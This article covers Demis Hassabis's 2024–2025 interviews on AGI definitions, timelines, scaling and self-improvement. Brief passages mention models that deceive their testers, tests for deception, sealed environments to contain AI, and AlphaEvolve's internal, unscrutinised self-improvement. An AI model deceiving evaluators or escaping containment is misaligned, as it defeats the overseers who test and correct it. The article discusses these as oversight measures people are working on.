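# Demis Hassabis on when AGI will arrive and who should oversee it: his podcast interviews of 2024 and 2025

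## Demis Hassabis and the interviews he gave

Demis Hassabis (born 1976) is a British AI researcher and entrepreneur. He co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, led it and its successor Google DeepMind until August 2026, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. During 2024 and 2025 he gave a series of long podcast interviews about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. Interviewers usually asked when he expected AGI to arrive. They also asked how far AI models can be improved by scaling, which means using more computing power and data with known methods. Researchers disagree about whether scaling can lead to AGI without new ideas.

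### Career

Hassabis played chess for England's junior teams as a boy and expected to make a career of it, he recalled in Hard Fork's *Google DeepMind C.E.O. Demis Hassabis on Living in an A.I. Future* (2025). He designed video games instead, then took a doctorate in neuroscience. He told Dwarkesh Patel in *Demis Hassabis* (2024) that his research concerned how the brain imagines things, which he likened to running a simulation. In 2010 he founded DeepMind in London with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Their goal from the start was AGI, at a time when, he told Patel with some exaggeration, "no one was thinking about AI let alone AGI". Google bought the company in 2014.

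DeepMind's early systems learned to play games, partly because a game gives a clear score to learn from. The most famous was AlphaGo, which in 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. AlphaGo combined a neural network, which evaluated positions and suggested promising moves, with a search that looked ahead. A more accurate network reduces the searching needed. Hassabis told Patel that AlphaGo looks at tens of thousands of positions before it moves, while a traditional chess engine looks at millions and a human grandmaster at a few hundred. In the second game AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that Go experts had never seen in that position. Hassabis told Hard Fork that he had been waiting for such a "spark of creativity" before turning to science, and that he then started the AlphaFold project.

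AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. Biologists had worked on that problem for fifty years, according to the introduction to Manyika and Hassabis, a published dialogue about AI and science. The second version, AlphaFold 2, largely solved it in 2020, and a year later Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet company that applies the same methods to drug discovery. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind, and put Hassabis in charge. That made him responsible for Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot and much of its search engine. By May 2025 he was calling his laboratory "the engine room of Google". He therefore gave the interviews both as a scientist with a long-standing interest in AGI and as an executive with products to sell.

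### The interviews

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, and Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, interviewed Hassabis twice for their podcast Hard Fork, first in *Demis Hassabis on the Path From Chatbots to A.G.I.* (2024). Patel and Lex Fridman each run an independent interview show with a technical audience. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz, who hosts Big Technology, spoke to Hassabis alone in January 2025 and again that May at Google I/O, Google's developer conference. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin joined the May interview on stage unannounced (VentureBeat, *At Google I/O, Sergey Brin makes surprise appearance*).

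Hannah Fry, a mathematician and broadcaster, presents Google DeepMind's podcast. She interviewed Hassabis in Google DeepMind's *Unreasonably Effective AI with Demis Hassabis* (2024) and again in the last episode of 2025. A transcript of the later episode, StationLM's *The Future of Intelligence with Demis Hassabis (Co-founder and CEO of DeepMind)* (2025), is dated 16 December.

| Date | Programme and host | Setting | Main subjects |
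|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February 2024 | Hard Fork, Roose and Newton | New York Times podcast, recorded two days earlier | New Google models, public opinion, AGI, existential risk |
| 28 February 2024 | Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel | Independent podcast | Scaling, planning, alignment, security of models, governance |
| 14 August 2024 | Google DeepMind: The Podcast, Fry | Company production | Chatbots, hype, emergent abilities, safety |
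| 23 January 2025 | Big Technology, Kantrowitz | Independent podcast | Progress towards AGI, creativity, models that deceive their testers |
| 20 May 2025 | Big Technology, Kantrowitz, with Brin | On stage at Google I/O | AGI, models that work with images and video, smart glasses |
| 23 May 2025 | Hard Fork, Roose and Newton | Google's headquarters, during the week of I/O | AGI, self-improvement, safety, jobs, public opinion |
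| 23 July 2025 | Lex Fridman Podcast #475, Fridman | Independent podcast | Simulating reality, physics, video games, AGI |
| 16 December 2025 | Google DeepMind: The Podcast, Fry | Company production | World models, uneven abilities, a possible AI bubble, the economy after AGI |

Of all these hosts, Patel pressed hardest on technical and safety questions. He asked whether models would still think in roughly human ways once their training relied more on rewarding correct outcomes and less on imitating human text. Hassabis replied by describing how video and sound connect a model to the physical world. Patel pointed out that this was a different matter, asked again, and added a harder question about how anyone would align a system smarter than a human, that is, make it reliably do what people intend. Hassabis then proposed better tests for deception, specialised AI tools to help scientists inspect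 a more general system, and sealed test environments that keep the AI in and hackers out. A detailed review, *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*, dismisses these proposals as "a grab bag of things one could try incrementally", but rates the conversation well above the previous week's Hard Fork episode, in which Hassabis mostly gave answers that the reviewer presumed he had given many times before.

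Roose and Newton questioned Hassabis harder in 2025, even though Google had arranged the interview and hosted it at its headquarters. They asked about AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Gemini models to propose and test improvements to computer programs. Google had run it on its own data centres for months before announcing it, and an AI safety specialist had told the hosts that this set a poor precedent for when a laboratory builds AGI. Hassabis answered that AlphaEvolve posed no such risk and that companies need both internal testing and outside scrutiny. When the hosts followed up, he admitted that he did not know the details of how his company had handled it. The hosts also declared their own conflicts of interest on air. The New York Times was suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright, and Newton's boyfriend worked at Anthropic, a rival laboratory in which Google had invested.

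Fry's series calls for more caution because Google DeepMind commissioned it, according to the credits on the company's own page, Google DeepMind's *The Podcast*. The company advertises the series in its podcast listing with the words "No hype. No spin", but a good part of the December 2025 episode is praise for the company's newest models. Fry did ask some awkward questions. She reminded Hassabis of his remark that, given the choice, he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer, and asked whether anything had been lost by taking the faster route. He said that "we lost and gained something", and that commercial success had set off a "pretty crazy race condition" in which rigorous science is harder to do. An executive has little reason to invent such an admission on his own company's programme, so it deserves more weight than anything he said there about how well placed Google was.

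The stage conversation with Brin is the least useful for learning what Hassabis would say under pressure, since he was speaking to developers at a product launch, alongside one of Google's founders. It is useful mainly for comparing the two men, who disagreed mildly about when AGI would come.

The transcripts vary in quality too. Patel and Kantrowitz publish their own, but neither is verbatim: a human editor prepared Patel's, and Kantrowitz describes his as "edited lightly for length and clarity". The editing seems harmless. *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis* quotes a rougher version of one passage on scaling, which differs from Patel's transcript only in a few filler words and a slip of grammar. Fridman also posts transcripts on his website.

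Software generated the other two transcripts. The podcast service Metacast warns readers that it used AI to produce its text of the 2025 Hard Fork interview. The text does not mark who is speaking, and it misspells Hassabis's name as "Asabas" and once as "August". StationLM's text of the December conversation with Fry has similar misspellings. Small errors elsewhere can change the meaning. In Metacast's text, when Hassabis is discussing the possibility that AGI will need another big breakthrough, he says "I would back off to do that". He almost certainly said "back us", meaning that he would bet on his own laboratory to find it. He told Fry in December that if more innovations were needed, "I would back us to be the place to do it". Metacast's text also has him describing AI as a technology that will "fit everyone in the world", where he probably said "affect".

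Hassabis often repeats himself, which helps with this sort of checking. He told Patel in February 2024 that about half of his lab's effort went into scaling and half into inventing new methods, and he gave Fry the same split almost two years later. The exact wording is less certain when he says something only once and the only record is a machine transcript.

### The Nobel Prize

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announced the Nobel Prize in Chemistry on 9 October 2024. David Baker, an American biochemist, received half for designing new proteins by computer. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper, who had led the AlphaFold team, shared the other half for predicting protein structures. Hassabis gave his Nobel lecture, "Accelerating scientific discovery with AI", in Stockholm on 8 December, as Isomorphic Labs' *Nobel Prize lecture* (2025) records.

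The award had nothing to do with AGI. AlphaFold does one job, and Hassabis told Fry that it is not a general model, although it uses some of the same techniques. The prize is good evidence that he can pick an important scientific problem and organise a team to solve it, but it does not directly support his forecasts about AGI or his ideas on how to govern it.

The Nobel Prize did change how journalists presented him. Patel opened in February 2024 by welcoming "the CEO of DeepMind", and Hard Fork billed him that month as the head of Google's AI division. After October, journalists often mentioned the prize first. Albergotti (2025) put it in the headline of an article about Google's AI strategy, *Demis Hassabis on what's next after his Nobel Prize*. Axios (2025) identified him as someone "who won a Nobel Prize last year" in a report about the dangers of an AI race, a subject far removed from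 his prize-winning work on proteins. Newton and Roose began their second interview by congratulating him. Some introductions still left the prize out. Less than two weeks after the announcement, Axios (2024) introduced him as the head of Google DeepMind and "one of the world's top AI pioneers" and mentioned the prize only in a photo caption. Fry did not mention it when she introduced him in December 2025.

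The Nobel Prize changed how interviewers introduced him more than what they asked, since they had been asking about the future of humanity well before it. The chapter list of Hard Fork's *Demis Hassabis on Chatbots to AGI* (2024), the video version of the February episode, shows that about half of the conversation dealt with AGI and its consequences, including his p(doom), the probability he assigns to AI causing a catastrophe. On the day of the award, the Nobel organisation's page about him, Nobel Prize Outreach's *Demis Hassabis* (2024), linked to that interview and to his August conversation with Fry. In Stockholm that December, according to Dawn, he was discussing how to make sure that all of humanity benefits from AI.

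The hosts of Hard Fork asked Hassabis whether people teased him for struggling with a printer now that he had a Nobel Prize. He said the prize was "more shield", a good excuse not to fix such things. He did not say it had given him a larger platform. The case that it did rests on how journalists and event organisers used his new title, and his standing was rising anyway as Gemini caught up with its competitors.

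### Public opinion

In February 2024 the Hard Fork hosts asked Hassabis about the public's poor opinion of AI. Pew Research Center surveys had found more concern than excitement about its growing use. Hassabis replied that people always worry about change and that the field had to "present concrete use cases that are clearly incredibly beneficial", as quoted in TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind co-founder looks to future of medical research aided by AI* (2024). His example was medicine. He said the average person had probably not heard of AlphaFold but would hear of it once it led to new drugs and cures for terrible diseases, which he thought was "only just a few years away". He expected AI-designed drugs to enter clinical testing within a couple of years.

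Fifteen months later the hosts reminded him of that answer and said that even more people seemed to have become "actively antagonistic toward AI". They suggested this was because people hear the big laboratories announcing that AI will eventually take their jobs, and do not want that. They asked him whether there had been enough good uses to shift opinion.

Hassabis did not dispute that hostility had grown. "I think we're working on those things," he said. "They take time to develop." This time his main example was a universal assistant, a program that would belong to its user and work on their behalf. He thought that in four or five years people might each manage a fleet of AI agents that build things for them or earn them money. He saw "radical abundance" further off, with AI helping to deliver new materials and fusion energy, and said that sharing the proceeds fairly would be a political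 question. He agreed that some form of universal high income would probably be necessary.

Hassabis's reply mostly did not address the hosts' explanation. The prospect of abundance after AGI is little comfort to someone who fears losing a job next year, and Hassabis acknowledged that the transition was a problem without saying how to handle it. Earlier in the interview he had predicted that over the next five to ten years AI would disrupt some jobs and create new, usually more interesting ones, as past technologies had done. He did not respond to the suggestion that the laboratories' own talk was turning people against them. Nor did he mention medicine in this answer, though it had been central to his case in 2024.

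Hassabis returned to this idea in August 2026, two and a half years later, still describing proof of AI's value as something to come. He wrote to his staff that it was "time for AI to prove its unequivocal value to the world" and that the best way to do so would be to help cure diseases like cancer.

### The change of role in 2026

In that message to staff, Hassabis also announced that he was giving up the day-to-day running of Google DeepMind. Google published it on 5 August 2026 with one from its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. According to *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026), Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and stayed on as head of Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over its operations as a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai.

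Hassabis said that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time to focus on the big picture and influence what happens next. Pichai said that Hassabis was already spending much of his time "engaging externally" and that they had long discussed a role devoted to shaping the future of AGI. Hassabis also wrote that Kavukcuoglu and other leaders had been in charge of the Gemini models "for a while", so the new titles seem to have confirmed an existing division of work.

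In the Fortune article *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, Nolan (2026) reported that Google's next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months behind its planned June launch and that several senior researchers had left for competitors. One of them was John Jumper, who had shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis and had moved to Anthropic. Alphabet's shares fell by about 5% on news of the reorganisation.

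## What Hassabis means by AGI

Hassabis gave his fullest definition of AGI on stage with Kantrowitz and Brin in May 2025. Kantrowitz said some people in the field wanted to drop the term because overuse had made it meaningless, and asked why Hassabis still thought it important. Hassabis answered that people were confusing two things, according to a transcript by The Singju Post. The first is what a typical person, or 90% of people, can do. He suggested calling that "typical human intelligence" and said reaching it would matter a great deal for the economy and for products. He kept the name AGI for the second, more theoretical idea: "what is the human brain as an architecture able to do".

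By architecture he meant the general design that all human brains share. Einstein's physics, Mozart's music and Marie Curie's discoveries are evidence of what that design makes possible, even though hardly anyone achieves such things. An AGI would have to be able to do the range of things that the best humans in history did. He uses the brain as his standard because it is the only evidence that general intelligence can exist. He had made the same point to Patel in 2024, adding that people make faster progress towards a goal once they know it is possible.

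Hassabis told Kantrowitz that an AGI would also have to understand emotion and the physical world around it. He regarded giving it emotions of its own as a design decision, and possibly an undesirable one.

Hassabis says his definition of AGI has never changed. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (Kantrowitz, 2025), recorded in January 2025, he described it as a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can. In May he told Hard Fork that an AGI should be able to do everything the human brain can do, "even theoretically". The two versions are compatible, but the May version is more exact and harder to satisfy, since the January one could also describe an ordinary, competent person. In 2025 he told Kantrowitz, Hard Fork and Fridman that existing systems fell short because they could not truly invent and were not consistent.

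### Invention

Hassabis uses "invention" to mean coming up with a question or idea worth pursuing, rather than answering someone else's question. When Perrigo (2025) asked him about AGI in April, in the TIME interview *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Hassabis said his test was whether an AI could have produced general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, from the information Einstein had.

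In July he described to Fridman how someone might run this test (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). Researchers would give a system everything written up to 1900 and see whether it came up with special and general relativity. The cut-off would prevent the system from repeating an answer it had read. The test would be hard to run, because modern models learn from far more text than survives from before 1900. The system would also have less to draw on than Einstein did. He completed general relativity in 1915 and used work done after 1900, including the geometry of space and time that Hermann Minkowski presented in 1908.

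Another of his tests is whether a system can invent a game as deep, elegant and beautiful as Go. Move 37 was a new strategy within an existing game. Hassabis told Fridman that current systems do well with very specific instructions, but that a request such as "invent a game as good as Go" would be too vague for them to narrow down to a problem they could work on. Success would be harder to judge than in the relativity test, which has a known answer.

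His example from mathematics is the conjecture, a proposed statement that nobody has yet proved. He told Hard Fork that solving one is "pretty good", but that inventing one as significant as the Riemann hypothesis is much harder. He told Fridman that a system should probably manage several of these feats, though not all, in more than one field.

Hassabis's account of how Einstein worked helps explain why he thinks current methods may not be enough. Patel asked whether Einstein had searched through possible theories much as AlphaGo searches through moves. Hassabis said brains don't work that way. He thought Einstein had an extremely accurate intuitive model of physics, which let him simulate situations in his mind and reach original ideas after considering only a few possibilities. Hassabis thinks AI systems need much more accurate world models, the term AI researchers use for a system's internal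 picture of how things behave.

### Consistency

Hassabis uses the phrase "jagged intelligence" for systems that are very good at some things and flawed at others. In May 2025 he said that anyone could find an obvious flaw in a chatbot within minutes, such as a high school maths problem it could not solve or a simple game it could not play. He thought a team of experts should need a couple of months to find such a flaw in an AGI. He regards consistency as part of what "general" means, so brilliant results in some fields would not make up for obvious gaps in others.

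Fridman asked how anyone would know that AGI had arrived. Hassabis proposed testing the system on tens of thousands of cognitive tasks that humans can do. Its developers might also give it to a few hundred of the world's top experts, people like the mathematician Terence Tao, for a month or two. If none of them found an obvious flaw, he would be fairly confident that the system was fully general. Fridman suspected that one astonishing achievement, like Move 37, would be more convincing than results on many tasks. Hassabis agreed that he would also look for such "lighthouse moments", and gave relativity and the new game as examples.

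The plan is reasonable because the experts might find gaps that the standard tasks missed, and the lighthouse moments would test whether a system can invent things. But he did not say how serious a flaw must be to count as obvious, or who would decide.

Hassabis said that experts in the field would check a claimed discovery, and that the system would explain its reasoning. He compared this to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen. He might never find Carlsen's best move himself, but he could follow an explanation of it afterwards. He said that being able to explain an idea simply is part of intelligence.

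### What he said was missing

| Date | Interviewer | What AI systems still lacked |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Patel | Planning and search, more reliable world models, memory of past conversations, personalisation, factual accuracy, imagination |
| January 2025 | Kantrowitz | Reasoning, hierarchical planning (breaking a large goal into smaller ones), long-term memory, consistency, invention |
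| April 2025 | Perrigo | The ability to generate hypotheses |
| May 2025 | Kantrowitz, with Brin | Invention, consistency, more accurate world models, better reasoning |
| July 2025 | Fridman | Invention and creativity, consistency |

Over these seventeen months Hassabis's emphasis moved from particular components, such as memory and planning, towards invention and consistency. This was partly because by May 2025 the leading laboratories had models that reasoned at length before answering, which he saw as the approach that had worked in AlphaGo. He said that AlphaGo played at about master level with its "thinking" turned off, and that turning it on added more than 600 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, and took it far beyond the world champion. He expected even larger gains in the real world, but warned that a world model is much harder to build than a model of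 a game, and that its errors can compound over a long plan.

The questions also differed. Patel had asked why chatbots had not yet automated more of the economy, so memory and personalisation were natural things for Hassabis to mention. He may therefore have left an item off a later list without thinking the problem was solved.

Hassabis told Fridman that five or ten years earlier he would have expected an AI to need a robot body, or at least simulated actions, to learn how objects behave. But Google's video generator, Veo 3, had learned a good deal about liquids, materials and light just from training on videos. He compared its grasp of physics to a child's intuition, and said that a true AGI would need a fuller model of how the world works.

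### The definition and the results of 2026

Hassabis told Perrigo in April 2025 that he was "pretty sure" AI would soon be able to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. He said solving one would not be enough for AGI, and asked whether a system could come up with a set of conjectures as interesting as those.

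His prediction came true within a year and a half. Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, with the help of an AI model in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude.

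Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the prime numbers, which thin out irregularly as numbers get larger. Mathematicians have a good formula for estimating how many primes lie below a given number, and the hypothesis sets a very tight limit on the estimate's error. Alpöge wrote the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had checked the proof.

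The proof does not meet Hassabis's invention test, because Riemann supplied the conjecture. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained an exact statement of it, so Alpöge and Claude had a fixed goal and a computer could check whether they had reached it. Hassabis's request for a new game as good as Go provides no fixed goal and no way for a computer to check success.

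Claude did not work alone either. MoveTheNeedle.news (2026) reports in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* that Alpöge chose the direction, starting with an easier setting and then moving to another where he hoped to combine two ideas. It also reports that he credits Claude with an important suggestion near the end. There is not yet the kind of explanation Hassabis described to Fridman. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

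Hassabis was asking for a question that other mathematicians would want to spend their careers on, which is a different achievement from proving a hard theorem. He said so nineteen months before the proof appeared, so he was not raising the bar in response to it. He may still draw too sharp a line between proving and inventing. Anyone who proves a hard theorem has to think of intermediate statements worth proving, and the Lean and Mathlib communities refer to "the new ideas in this proof". This makes the result more impressive than his remark to Perrigo might suggest.

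Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that the methods behind this result should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including building better AI. If he is right, AI could become extremely powerful, and dangerous, well before it met Hassabis's definition of AGI.

Models do better on a test of novelty in the narrower sense. *AlienBench* (2026) compares models' descriptions of alien creatures with those of people recruited online, scoring how far the features depart from familiar ones. The people scored lower than the worst model. On this measure, AI has passed the typical person, the level that Hassabis declined to call AGI. But the test measures only how unfamiliar the creatures are, and a good conjecture must also lead to further discoveries.

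The best evidence on consistency comes from a paper by Hassabis's former laboratory. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family. Questions that depend on seeing accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these than with text questions.

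These models were far more reliable than the chatbots Hassabis described in 2025, but they would still fail his test, because an expert given two months would certainly find a mistake such as a miscounted mug. However, the researchers chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so the percentages are a poor measure of how often the models go wrong in ordinary use.

### Objections to the definition

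No single person could do everything Einstein, Mozart and Curie did, so Hassabis's standard for AGI may be higher than any human intelligence ever observed. He answers that he is describing the brain's design, not any one brain. This explains his choice of examples but does not fully meet the objection, because researchers can only test a particular system. A person raised to be a physicist does not also have to compose operas to count as generally intelligent. His remark to Fridman that several lighthouse moments would be enough makes the standard more reasonable.

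Fridman objected to the demand for consistency. He said experts would soon take a system's remarkable abilities for granted and focus on its mistakes, although humans have obvious limits too, such as his own stuttering. On SimpleBench, a set of trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, nine people averaged only 83.7%, and the site has struck out its earlier statement that this beat every model. Hassabis did not directly answer the point about human flaws. The best reply is that human weaknesses are usually easier to anticipate, since we can trust someone who does research mathematics to count mugs correctly. Even so, a fair version of Hassabis's test would give people the same tasks and compare the results.

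A demanding definition of AGI can also delay a company's accountability for what it has built. If governments attached special safeguards to AGI, a system that could do most people's jobs might escape them because it had never invented anything like relativity. Hassabis had an interest in this because he ran one of the companies the safeguards would bind. But he did not use his definition to argue for delaying safeguards. He told Perrigo that society was not ready and that the world needed standards for how AI systems are built and used. Rules that apply to particular capabilities, whether or not a system is called AGI, would largely avoid the problem.

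Hassabis complained that others had set the bar for AGI too low. When Perrigo told him that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AGI sooner than he did, Hassabis replied that this partly depended on the definition. He said there had been "a lot of watering down", for reasons that included raising money, but did not say who had done it or give an example. Perrigo suggested that technologists define AGI as a system that does economically valuable work better or more cheaply than a human, while Hassabis had a scientist's definition. Hassabis called this "a great way of phrasing it".

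The accusation about money is plausible, because a company that depends on investors gains from making AGI seem close. But Google also benefits from a definition that none of its rivals has met. There are also good reasons to prefer the economic definition, which is easier to measure and concerns the change most likely to affect people's livelihoods. Hassabis himself called typical human intelligence "a very important milestone". Because their definitions differ, he and his rivals may be forecasting different events when they give a date for AGI.

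## When he said AGI would arrive

In February 2024 Patel asked Hassabis when he expected AGI to arrive. Hassabis said he had no "prescribed specific numbers", because human ingenuity often produces surprises that could move the date. During 2025 he gave ranges and odds, and said whether he expected AGI before or after 2030. The last statement in the table comes from a San Francisco conference, which Axios covered in *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025).

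| Date | Interviewer | His words | Years implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2024 | Patel | "I wouldn't be surprised if we had AGI-like systems within the next decade" | By early 2034 |
| 14 August 2024 | Fry | "I wouldn't be surprised" if it comes "in the next decade" | By mid-2034 |
| 23 January 2025 | Kantrowitz | "I think we're probably three to five years away" | 2028 to 2030 |
| April 2025 | Perrigo | "Maybe we're five to 10 years out" | 2030 to 2035 |
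| 20 May 2025 | Kantrowitz, with Brin (The Singju Post) | "more on a five to 10 year time scale"; "just after" 2030 | 2030 to 2035; about 2031 |
| 23 May 2025 | Hard Fork | "the most mass of that is between five and 10 years from now" | Mid-2030 to mid-2035 |
| 23 July 2025 | Lex Fridman Podcast | "50% chance by in the next five years, so by 2030 let's say" | Even odds by 2030 |
| 4 December 2025 | Axios | "I think we're like 5 to 10 years away" | Late 2030 to late 2035 |

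Hassabis committed to very little in his two statements from 2024. Someone who thought AGI would most likely arrive in 2040 could also say that they would not be surprised if it arrived in 2034.

The 2025 statements are more precise, but they do not all agree. In January 2025 Hassabis said three to five years, which means between January 2028 and January 2030. In May 2025 he said five to ten years, which means between May 2030 and May 2035. The ranges do not overlap, and the midpoint of the second is almost four years later. Hassabis did not say that he had changed his mind or mention any setback in research. He gave the January figure after Kantrowitz, the host, suggested "a couple years", so he may just have been extending that guess.

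From April to December he kept to "five to ten years". Taken literally, his December estimate put AGI eight months later than his April one, even though he was describing rapid progress. He was probably using a round figure without recalculating it. He could be just as imprecise in the other direction. In June, *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"* (Wilkins, 2025) reported his claim that AGI would let people start colonizing the galaxy in 2030, which would require AGI to arrive by then.

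### Whether the odds fit the ranges

Hassabis told both Perrigo and Hard Fork that he thinks of his timeline as a probability distribution over possible dates. In May he put most of the probability between May 2030 and May 2035. In July he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030.

If the five-year window holds more than half of the probability, less than half is left for the years before and after it, so the chance of AGI before May 2030 must be under 50%. The July statement may contradict this, depending on what "by 2030" means.

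If Hassabis meant before the start of 2030, the two statements are incompatible. If he meant by the end of 2030, they can both be true, because the last seven months of that year count towards both. He might, for example, have given AGI a 40% chance of arriving before late May 2030, 10% for the rest of that year, 42% from 2031 to May 2035, and 8% for any later date. That makes 50% by the end of 2030 and 52% between late May 2030 and May 2035. The second reading works only if the probability of AGI arriving in those seven months is greater than the probability of it arriving after May 2035.

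His own wording was "in the next five years", a period that ends in July 2030. The overlap then shrinks to two months, and he would have to think AGI more likely to arrive in those two months than at any time after May 2035. That is hard to believe, because he thought AGI might need discoveries that nobody had made yet.

Read strictly, the May and July statements conflict slightly. But Hassabis was speaking off the cuff, and by "the most mass" he may have meant only the central part of his estimate. A median of 2030 or 2031 would fit both statements and his answer of "just after" 2030 reasonably well. The January range is too early for that median, and the December range is somewhat too late.

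### The 20-year project

Hassabis explains his timeline by going back to DeepMind's founding in 2010. He told Patel, Fry and Hard Fork that he and his colleagues thought of AGI then as roughly a 20-year project, which would put its arrival around 2030. He told Patel that such projects are usually "always 20 years away", and that it was "kind of amazing" for this one to be on track. In June 2026 he was still saying that the "broad arcs" of the original plan had gone "unbelievably well", according to McDowell's (2026) report on his talk at Stanford's business school.

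On this basis he told Hard Fork that his timeline had been "pretty consistent" since 2010. That fairly describes his central date, since nearly everything he said in 2024 and 2025 is compatible with AGI arriving in about 2030. But his ranges changed, and the one he had given Kantrowitz only four months earlier ended before his new one began.

The claim is also easy to satisfy, because a "roughly" 20-year project could finish in 2028 or 2033 and still count as on schedule. A founder who has worked towards a date for fifteen years may be slow to give it up, so the estimate's long history is not a strong reason to trust it.

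### Scaling and breakthroughs

Hassabis told Hard Fork he was uncertain for three reasons: it is hard to predict anything precisely five to ten years ahead, people disagree about the definition of AGI (his own bar is high), and he didn't know how many more breakthroughs AGI would take. He counts an idea as a breakthrough if it is as important as AlphaGo or the transformer, the neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that today's language models use.

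His view of how likely such breakthroughs were to be necessary varied a little:

- In February 2024 he told Patel that nobody knew whether scaling would hit a wall. His "loose betting" was that AGI would need both scaling and invention.
- In May 2025 he said on stage that AGI "may require one or two more new breakthroughs" (The Singju Post).
- In July he told Fridman that it was "kind of 50/50" whether scaling existing methods would be enough.
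- In December he told Axios that his guess was one or two breakthroughs in addition to scaling. He also told Fry on Google DeepMind's podcast that "you're going to need both".

In July he had said that AGI was as likely to come from scaling alone as to need new breakthroughs, but by the end of the year he was again leaning towards thinking breakthroughs would be needed. Google DeepMind continued to split its resources evenly between scaling and the search for breakthroughs.

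His doubts about whether scaling would be enough help explain why his range of dates was so wide. If AGI also needs new breakthroughs, nobody can predict when they will come by extrapolating a trend. As an illustration, if AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 if scaling is enough, and a 20% chance if it is not, then even odds on scaling give an overall chance of half of 80% plus half of 20%, or 50%. These figures are hypothetical, but they show how his July odds on scaling could be consistent with his July odds on 2030.

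Scaling does not reliably predict the date either. Hassabis told Patel that a laboratory can make each generation of models at most about ten times bigger than the last, because it has to adjust its training methods at every new size. Researchers can often predict a model's training loss, a measure of its errors during training, but he said a lower loss does not always improve mathematics or other skills people care about.

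Hassabis's belief in breakthroughs is somewhat self-interested. He told Fridman that Google and DeepMind had produced perhaps 80% to 90% of the ideas underlying modern AI, and that he quite liked it "when the terrain gets harder", because inventing things is harder than copying them. If AGI needs new inventions, his laboratory has a better chance of building it first. But he was also paying for work on reaching AGI without breakthroughs, which suggests that he really was unsure whether they were needed.

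### Self-improvement

AI systems might also shorten the timeline by helping to build better ones. When Patel asked in 2024 whether AGI would speed up AI research, Hassabis said it was possible and depended partly on how society chose to use the first AGI systems. A year later he told Perrigo that an automated researcher able to contribute meaningfully to AI research was "a few years away".

His main example in 2025 was AlphaEvolve. As he described it to Hard Fork, a fast Gemini model proposes many changes to a program and a stronger one criticises them. The system scores the results and starts the next round from the best. Most of the stranger suggestions make no sense, but occasionally one leads to a useful result that a more cautious search would have missed. Google used AlphaEvolve to schedule work in its data centres, to help design chips and to speed up matrix multiplication, the basic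 calculation in training AI models. By making training faster, AlphaEvolve did use AI to improve AI, in a small way.

Hassabis called it "a very nascent self-improvement thing". People still made decisions at various points, the gains were a matter of percentage points, and it worked only where a computer could check the answer. When Kantrowitz asked whether he was trying to cause an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement speeds up the next, he answered "No, not an uncontrolled one" (The Singju Post). He pointed out that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, had taught itself chess and Go from scratch in under 24 hours, but said the real world was far messier than a game.

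He told Fridman that an instruction like "make a better version of yourself" was too vague for current systems. His test was whether one of them could have invented the transformer in 2017, and he doubted that AlphaEvolve could. Fridman suggested that a long series of small improvements might be enough, with an occasional leap. Hassabis replied that no system had clearly shown it could make the leaps. He could imagine the whole process running without people one day, but was not sure this was desirable.

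Hassabis's doubt about leaps is reasonable, but small improvements can still bring the date forward. If AI helps researchers test ideas faster, they may find the missing breakthrough sooner, even if no AI system thinks of it.

### Before and after the Nobel Prize

Eight months before his Nobel Prize was announced, Hassabis declined to give numbers for when AGI would arrive, but three months after the announcement he gave a range. The timing suggests that the prize might have made him bolder.

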